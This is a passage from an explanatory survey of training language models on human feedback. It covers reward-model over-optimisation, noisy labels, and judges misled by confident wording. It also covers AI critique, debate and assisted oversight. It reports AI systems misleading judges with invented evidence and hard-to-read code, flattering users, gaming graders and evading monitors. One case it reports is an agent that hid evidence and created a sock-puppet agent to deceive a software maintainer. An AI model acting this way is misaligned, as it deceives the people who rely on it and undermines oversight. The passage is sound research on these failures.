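Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for output y on input x. The two π terms are the probabilities that the new and starting models would write y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05. If the new model is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a summary, the logarithm is 3.0 and the summary loses 0.15 points. The penalty keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. It also discourages the language model from giving nearly the same answer every time.

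The average of that logarithm over the new model's outputs is the KL divergence, a common measure of drift. It was 14 for Stiennon and colleagues' larger final model, so its typical summary was about a million times as likely as it had been at the start. Modest changes to each token can add up to this, since a summary can have up to 48 tokens and making each about a third more likely is enough.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in detail. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in judge and counted its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against those. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true quality followed

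true quality = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a is how quickly quality rises at first, and b is how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5 and is back where it started at d = 5. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with b × ln d in place of b × d.

Larger reward models and more labels both helped. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The drift penalty did not raise the best quality Gao and colleagues could reach. It worked like stopping the training early, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

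Random errors in a reward model are less dangerous than systematic ones. Suppose each score is the true quality plus random noise, and the noise varies as much as the quality does. Picking outputs with high scores then partly picks errors in their favour, and only half of any apparent gain is real. The real gain is smaller than it looks, but noise of this simple kind can't make quality fall. Quality falls only if the reward model is wrong in a consistent direction about unfamiliar outputs. It may have learned that longer answers are better, for instance, from data in which no answer was long enough to be tedious.

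Later work has found over-optimisation in other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it in training on rubrics. On medical questions, the measure of true quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score being optimised rose to 72%. On science questions, true quality fell by 22 points.

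Optimising a language model against a reward model is dangerous when the reward model's errors favour something the language model can easily do more of, such as apologising or writing at length. Other errors can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same amount to every score, which does no harm because it still ranks every output correctly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that optimisation systematically pushes models into whatever the reward model fails to measure, which is too strong as a general law.

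How far a developer can safely go also depends on how many labels there are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the improvement, under simplified assumptions:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is how much true quality varies between outputs, and p reflects how far labels from one prompt carry over to others. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing K further can't raise the limit and may do harm. Because the logarithm grows slowly, doubling M justifies increasing K by only about 0.7.

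Aouad and colleagues checked the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model as the judge. The best quality they could reach grew as the formula predicts, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models. The pattern also held, with a slightly looser fit, when about a third of the labels were flipped. However, they only selected or reweighted finished answers and did not train a language model on the scores. Like Gao and colleagues' experiments, theirs leave out the separate problem of outputs that persuade the judges themselves.

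### Why labels have to be refreshed

Even perfect labels are not enough once the agent behaves in ways that none of them cover. The synthetic oracle labelled Pong clips without error, but Christiano and colleagues' agents still sometimes got stuck in endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true score from the early clips, and the agent maximised that part. If the oracle had later compared an endless rally with a won point, it would have preferred the won point, and the reward model could have learned the missing part of the score.

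Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much refreshing the reward model improves final quality. If a developer splits the same total drift into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, quality should rise by b × d × ln k. Using two rounds instead of one adds 0.69 × b × d, a third round adds 0.41 × b × d, and a fourth adds 0.29 × b × d. The estimate assumes that a and b are the same in every round.

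In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with small models and a simulated judge. In the first round, quality collapsed when they trained for too long. Over-optimisation shrank in later rounds but never disappeared, and for most versions of the method the gains levelled off after the third round. These results are roughly what one would expect from the estimate.

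The version that worked best trained each reward model on all the comparisons so far, as Stiennon and colleagues had done, and restarted the language model from its original state each round. A language model that had already over-optimised often failed to recover when its training continued, even with a better reward model. A developer should therefore keep the old labels and a copy of the starting model.

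### Errors that accuracy doesn't reveal

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether judges would notice if a reply they had rejected was recorded as their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After ten of the comparisons, a page showed one of the two replies under a heading that said the person had selected it as the better one, and asked them to explain why. On four of those ten pages, the reply was the one they had rejected.

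The 50 people had four swaps each, 200 in total, and objected to only 18. The other 91% went unnoticed, and 39 people missed all four of theirs. One person had to choose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star. They picked the one about the planet Venus, but after the swap they praised the other for its "specific and accurate information", although it said that Lucifer is a planet.

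People may have had a real preference in some of the cases behind the 91% figure. In 69 of the 200 explanations, the reasons fitted the reply the person had originally chosen, so they may not have read the page carefully. Another 71 were too vague to match either reply ("Good response. I like it"). Only 42, or 21%, clearly defended the swapped reply. Some people who hadn't objected at the time described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

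The sample is small, and the page showed only one reply, whereas professional labelling software often shows both. AI models also sorted most of the explanations. The experiment is still good evidence that asking judges to explain their choices won't reliably catch a mixed-up label. Asking people the same question twice gives more direct evidence that preferences themselves are unstable, as in the study where ten people favoured the same reply 68% of the time after three days.

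Wu then looked at what wrong labels do to a reward model. This part was a simulation, in which Wu flipped labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic and trained two reward models on the result. Testing used separate comparisons with their original labels. These are the results for the smaller reward model:

| Labels flipped at random | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the preference changed |
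|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

When 10% of the labels were flipped, the reward model's preference changed on 11% of the test pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, a drop few developers would worry about. About 6% of the pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the accuracy figure. Some of these changes would probably have occurred between any two training runs.

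As more labels were flipped, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies shrank much faster than accuracy did. The gap halved at 16% flipped labels for the smaller reward model and at 33% for the larger one. This is close to what the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, though Wu treats it as a hidden failure. Under the formula, randomly flipping 20% of labels turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 1 without changing which reply scores higher.

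A better reason to worry is that the reward model's scores depended more on reply length as the labels got worse. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Even when half of the labels were flipped, so that they carried no information, the model still tended to rank longer replies higher.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. The improvement over a random pick shrank as more labels were flipped, and was zero at 50%. Yet even the reward model trained on pure noise gave its picks higher scores when it had more replies to choose from, as any scoring rule would, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. The size of the improvement is harder to trust, because Wu measured true quality with the reward model trained on clean labels, which gave that model an unfair advantage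 over the others.

Errors on close calls did the most harm. Wu again flipped 30% of the labels, but this time chose either the pairs with the widest score gaps (the easy pairs) or those with the narrowest (the close calls). Flipping the easy pairs changed the smaller reward model's preference on 23% of test pairs and left most of the signal intact. Flipping the close calls changed its preference on 40%, nearly as many as flipping half of all labels at random did, and almost destroyed the signal in both reward models.

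Real judges are also most likely to make mistakes when two replies are close in quality, so flipping labels at random may understate the damage. But Wu's targeted test probably overstates it, because it reversed the labels on all of the closest pairs. A judge who can't tell which reply is better would still label about half of those pairs correctly, and the correct labels would partly cancel the wrong ones.

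Wu could detect flipped labels, even at a rate of 10%, by comparing several reward models with others trained on clean data. Most developers have no clean data, but they could pay for reference judgements on a few hundred close pairs and use them to check the reward model's choices and its preference for longer responses.

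## When judges cannot tell correct from convincing

Checking labels against reference judgements works only if someone can find out the right answer. On some tasks the judges can't, or can't in the time they have, so they label a convincing wrong answer the same way as a right one.

### What a model learns from fallible judges

The concern about such tasks rests on an argument in four steps.

1. A model trained on judgements learns whatever predicts them.
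2. Mistakes unrelated to anything in the output average out over many labels, so the model can become more accurate than any single judge.
3. Mistakes that follow a visible feature, such as a confident tone, don't average out, and the reward model counts the feature as part of quality.
4. Training then pushes the language model towards outputs with more of that feature.

The first step is almost true by definition, because developers train a reward model to predict the judges' choices. But if judges prefer an answer because they checked it against a document that the reward model doesn't receive, the model has to predict their choices from something else, such as how well argued the answer sounds.

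With enough labels, a reward model can rank outputs correctly despite judges' random mistakes, so it can be right even on pairs that a given judge gets wrong. But averaging their labels can't supply knowledge that none of the judges had.

For the third step, suppose a careful explanation is one point better than a confident one, but the judges treat a confident tone as worth 1.5 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, they choose the worse explanation 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 62% of the time. Collecting more labels or adding more judges only makes the wrong order more certain. The step fails if tone and accuracy usually go together, since rewarding confidence would then mostly reward accuracy. It also fails if some judges distrust confidence as much as others trust it.

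The fourth step depends on how the language model can raise its score. Giving right answers may be the easiest way if the model can find them and judges favour them even slightly, but when the task is too hard for the model, sounding more convincing may be the only way.

Unlike over-optimisation of a reward model, this makes people like the outputs more, not less.

### Confident wording and unnoticed errors

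Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the third step by changing the tone of answers. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Some prompts contained an instruction, hidden from the judges, to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked the errors they saw in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

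| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd's ranking of the styles by accuracy was the reverse of the researchers'. The crowd reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of their rate for assertive ones. A developer who relied on the crowd would have picked the assertive style as the most accurate.

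The figures are rough, because 300 answers spread over five writing styles leave about 60 for each. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But neither the small sample nor the difference in length explains why the crowd missed so many errors in the assertive answers.

Inattention doesn't explain it well either. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers to a different question, and workers rated them lower than the genuine answer over 97% of the time. Workers also had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but few would have had time to verify many. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median worker made over £13 an hour, which means spending less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

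Complex wording, unlike some other impressive features, did not mislead the crowdworkers. They reported factual errors at about the same rate in simply worded answers (5.1%) as in complex ones (4.4%). A developer therefore has to test which features affect the judges.

A separate group of workers rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, factual errors lowered these ratings much less than refusals did. In the second, the ratings correlated with how assertive the answers seemed (0.68). This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high ratings, since good answers may also seem more assertive.

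The evidence on the fourth step is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The comparison does show that a less assertive model can be rated just as highly, so developers can look for models like that.

### Higher approval without higher accuracy

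*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the whole argument by having people judge a model's answers before and after training. The questions came from two tasks with known answers, 250 from each.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 people with experience of this kind of reading, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so the judges had to skim or search. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

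The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other, more general one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule imitated the judges, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

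| | Reading, specialised reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the specialised reward model, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

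Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Most individual judges got worse, including 90% of those who judged programs, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. The judges didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540). When the researchers trained the models on correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to have come from the imperfect rewards, not the training method.

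The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for one answer. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which revealed its error to judges. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so judges relied on three to five tests of their own, and wrong programs could pass them all. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the judge but passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the judge's first test.

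### Was the training realistic?

In December 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an ICLR Blogposts article for the conference that had published the study. They had planned to build on the reading experiment, but noticed that their trained models answered with the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

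Chandna and colleagues traced this to how the training code handled the passages. It cut each one to fewer than 500 tokens. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions, so the language model usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward model couldn't have recognised the right answer either, because it received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. Training could therefore improve little except how good the argument sounded.

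Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup and reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model write out its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To separate the effects of these changes, they kept the new model but removed the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the passages account for most of the improvement. In their rerun of the original setup, the reward had risen while accuracy fell. That didn't happen here, so the missing passages alone can't explain it, and the older model or its prompt probably contributed. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy stood still, and accuracy also stood still here, so this test doesn't rule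 out misleading answers.

Wen and colleagues replied that much widely used training software cuts long texts, and that companies outside the largest laboratories may not have the computing power to avoid it. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The comparison is partly fair, because their own judges could not have read a whole passage in three minutes. But those judges could search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The paper did not mention these choices, so readers had no reason to think the experiment differed from ordinary RLHF.

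The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often the repaired model's wrong answers would fool people. They did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read.

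The human study is still good evidence that people approve more wrong answers when training has rewarded a model for sounding right but given it little chance of finding the correct answer, though it is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. In the repaired setup, the model could find the right answers, and training made it more accurate even though its reward came from a general model of people's preferences. But a developer could accidentally recreate the original conditions by training on questions too hard for the model or by giving the reward model too little of what the judges saw.

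### Flattery

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. They say this has already happened in commercial products, but because of feedback from users rather than hired judges.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update is a well-known case of a product that went wrong after training on users' feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them.) OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

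The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI did not establish how much the clicks contributed.

The tests before release didn't stop the update. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The users were a poor check on flattery because they tended to like it.

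Users usually give a thumbs-up before they know how the advice turned out. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Hired judges can rate replies to a stranger's question and follow instructions to penalise flattery, whereas users usually rate replies to their own questions, often about their own plans or beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but have not tested, that models become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour a reply that agrees with it. Hired judges can also share a common misconception or prefer a supportive reply out of politeness, so using them probably reduces sycophancy without eliminating it.

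Shapira and colleagues also work out when training makes flattery more common. Take a message in which the user states something false, and divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. Training with the standard drift penalty, if carried through perfectly, multiplies the probability of each reply by an amount proportional to exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If every agreeing reply scores g points more than every correcting one, then

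new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(g/β)

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false statement 20% of the time, or odds of 0.25. With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, scoring agreeing replies just 0.1 points higher multiplies those odds by 7.4, and the trained model agrees 65% of the time. If correcting replies score 0.1 points higher instead, it agrees only 3% of the time. A small difference in reward can therefore determine whether training causes flattery or nearly eliminates it.

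In practice, scores vary within each group, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make flattery more common under strong optimisation, even if agreeing replies score lower on average. But if the starting model almost never agrees with false statements, there is very little flattery for training to amplify.

The reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies comes from the judges' preferences. If the reward model fits these preferences perfectly, the average gap equals the average log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing reply. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose judges compare ten agreeing replies with one correction. They prefer nine of the ten to the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of these comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are (9 × 0.41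 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the agreeing replies get a lower average reward than the correction.

Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers then sampled several ordinary replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest. This is largely expected, since they used a reward model both to compare agreeing with correcting replies and to select the highest-scoring ones. It also means that optimizing harder for reward should make the model correct the user more often on most of these prompts. Even so, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than it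 was before that training.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false statement, and calculate the smallest penalty that stops such agreement from increasing. A developer would need a program that reliably detects this agreement, and the language model might learn to agree in ways the program misses.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with video clips and contractors, is now much more pessimistic about where this kind of training leads. Field (2026), in *Sock puppets*, reports that Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field describes the concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create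 confusion to undermine governments*, adds Christiano's remark that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants.

In Christiano's example, the UK AI Security Institute tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and then had to deal with a human maintainer. It hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent, posing as a user of the software, to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. The maintainer was in effect a judge, since the agent wanted approval for something that did not deserve it. The example is good evidence that a current system can deceive a judge on purpose, but it doesn't show that human feedback taught the system to do so.

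There is wider evidence that models game their grading. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that developers' own reports on recent leading models describe them earning high scores without doing the task as intended. They also warn that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as in the fourth step of the argument, but with a program as the judge instead of a person.

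Cheating may be becoming less common. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This would be very good news if the tests still catch cheating as well as they used to, but that is harder to establish as models get better at recognising tests.

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano expected better graders and fixes for known cheats to help for the next few generations of models, but he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. The experiments with human judges support the narrower claim that people can approve of the wrong thing and that training can make this worse. The three-year forecast also depends on how fast AI improves and how developers respond,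 and the experiments provide no evidence about either.

### Signs that a developer can measure

A developer can look for trouble long before any of this is settled. The most useful tool is again a set of questions with known answers, this time ones that the judges find hard. Approval on these questions breaks down as

approval = accuracy × (share of right answers approved) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers approved)

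Suppose a model is right half the time, and judges approve 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so overall approval is 55%. After training, approval rises to 65%. The model may now be right 83% of the time, with judges approving right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, or it may still be right half the time, with judges now approving 60% of its wrong answers. Approval alone can't distinguish a large improvement from none, so the clearest warning sign is a rise in approval without a rise in reference accuracy.

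The share of wrong answers that judges approve is worth tracking separately. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so that changes in which questions the model failed could not distort the comparison. About 65 wrong answers from each version would usually be enough to detect a rise as large as theirs, from 41% to 65%. Detecting a five-point rise would take about 1,500 from each.

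**Growing confidence in wrong answers** is another bad sign, because a developer can send doubtful answers to an expert but has no reason to send ones that every judge is sure of. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, judges approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained. In the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the judges knew the problems were hard.

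Confidence is only worth measuring if judges have a reason to report it honestly. Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict on a program given with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one, but $2 for an answer of "50%". A judge with no idea could therefore expect $5 by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting doubt. The researchers wanted to discourage 50% answers, and advise caution in reading the confidence figures. A better scheme would pay, for example,

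$4 × (1 − (confidence − outcome)²)

where the outcome is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A judge who is 75% sure then expects $3.25 for reporting 75% and $3.00 for claiming certainty.

Some checks on judges work even when nobody knows the right answers. Following Hosking and colleagues, a developer can rewrite an answer in a more confident tone, keep every factual claim unchanged, and see whether judges report fewer errors. If they do, the tone is influencing them, and a reward model trained on their labels will probably learn to reward that tone.

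The developer can also give some judges much more time with the same pairs of answers. If haste causes only random mistakes, extra time should make the preferred model win more clearly, say 65% of comparisons instead of 60%. A lead that shrinks or reverses suggests that the quick verdicts depended on something judges discount when they read carefully. Wen and colleagues kept their time limits fixed, so we don't know how many of their judges would have changed their minds with enough time to finish the passage.

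## Using AI to assist or replace human judges

When human judges are slow, expensive or easily misled, a developer can use another AI model to assist or replace them. An assisting model points out faults or looks up evidence, but a person still gives the label. A replacement model gives the labels itself, and people only set the standard and check a sample of its verdicts. Assistance can easily become replacement by accident when a person accepts whatever the model suggests, which leaves the decisions to a model that nobody has tested as a judge.

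### Critiques, debates and smaller questions

The simplest kind of assistance is a written critique. A judge might read a contract twice without seeing that clause 4 contradicts clause 11, but can confirm the contradiction in a minute once a model points it out.

In a feasibility study described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), detailed AI critiques covered a lot of ground but also influenced which issues the human supervisors looked at. AI critics can also invent faults. When *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) gave AI reviewers only the text of scientific papers, some wrote confident, specific criticisms of figures they hadn't been given. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports a study of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals, in which GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, compared with 48.2%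 for the top-rated human review. However, the AI's individual criticisms were less often correct. Critiques like these can help a judge, but they are risky if the judge can't recognize and reject the bad criticisms.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks a winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, based on an argument from the theory of computation. Suppose the claim is that White can force a win from some chess position within 40 moves. A full proof needs an answer to every possible defence, which is far more than anyone could read. In a debate, one model plays White, the other plays the best defence it can find, and the judge looks only at the final position. If both play perfectly, that one game settles the claim. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that a judge with limited time could use debate to settle any problem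 in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger than the class of problems whose answers have short proofs. The argument requires perfect debaters and a judge who never misreads the final position, so only experiments can show whether it carries over to people.

A developer can also break a task into parts that a non-expert can check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking assistant that splits a sentence into separate claims and searches for evidence on each. "The bridge opened in 1932 and was then the longest in the world" becomes two claims, and someone who knows nothing about bridges can look up both. This works less well when quality depends on how the parts fit together, since every paragraph of a legal memo can be correct while the memo answers the wrong question. False alarms also add up, so a checker who wrongly objects to 5% of sound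 parts will find fault with about 40% of ten-part answers that contain no errors.

### Testing non-experts who have help

To test whether AI assistance helps judges, researchers need questions that the judges can't answer alone but someone else can. The usual design, called sandwiching, uses a model that is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts answer with the model's help, and the experts take part only at the end, when their answers serve as the reference. The assisted non-experts have to beat both the unaided non-experts and the model alone. If they beat only the unaided non-experts, they may have just copied the model.

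An early test by Bowman and colleagues (2022) met this standard. People who chatted with a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People may simply have talked for longer about harder questions. But the pattern would also appear if people gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. That strategy does better than people or the model alone only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will stop working as models improve.

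Recchia and colleagues then ran their own test with questions that few participants could answer from memory. Each of the 192 participants got four two-choice questions, one each on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better to accept its answer every time.

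People caught some of the model's mistakes. The model's own answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, making 192 such questions in all, and people got 72 of these right. In 40 of the 72, they had caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. In another 20, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. But people scored 71% overall, so they also got about 100 questions wrong where the model had been right.

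Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the other participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### Evidence without a verdict

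Jain and colleagues tested which parts of a fact-checking model's output help people and which mislead them. The task was to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and especially careful human raters provided the reference labels. The model was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Online workers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it gave about the best result on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be a little smaller.

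They then showed different parts of the assistant's output to separate groups of workers. These are the workers' individual results on the 280 hard sentences:

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

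Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning made people agree with it more often whether it was right or wrong, with no clear overall benefit. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because it had often found good evidence but misread it. One group saw two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, a kind of one-round debate, and did about as well as people with no help. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of splitting sentences into claims, because people saw the list of claims only together with the AI's reasoning.

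When people saw only the quotations, their majority vote on the hard sentences was 84.5% accurate, and the combined system was 91.3% accurate. Practice may explain part of this result, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the combined system was 90.3% accurate with more experienced workers who had no help. By then the quotations no longer improved the workers' accuracy, and the full output with its confidence score reduced it. Developers therefore have to keep testing the assistant on the people who use it. Jain and colleagues also cite research that reduced over-reliance by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice.

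### Debates before human and AI judges

The first experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a passage. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors under consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent has a strong incentive to bring that evidence up. A 2024 study found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

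In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. They wrote pairs of statements on ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and chose participants so that about half held a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three short turns. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while accuracy in another group, which heard from a single adviser, fell from 51% to 49%.

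The improvement is real but easy to overrate. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it would also have improved if people had simply guessed the second time. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Among people who had read a debate, however, those at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group. Combining several people's votes after the debate also raised accuracy, to between 62% and 65%, but letting them discuss the debate added nothing.

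The same debates affected AI judges differently. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. It also fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that could be chance. All three started out more accurate than the human judges, so on these questions a developer would have got better labels by asking GPT-5.2 directly. But researchers want debate for questions that no trusted model can answer, and an experiment with known answers can only approximate that situation.

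Debate may also be useful in training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training debaters to argue before a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another study they cite, training with debate led to less gaming of the reward than ordinary AI feedback did. The gap in ability between judge and debaters may limit how well debate works. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a 2025 comparison of four oversight games found that debate performed best, but success fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

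### A working example with video descriptions

The video project by Cen and colleagues swaps the usual roles, so that the AI writes and people criticise. It works like this:

1. People label features that are easy to miss, such as camera shake or a change of focus.
2. A model drafts a description from the labels.
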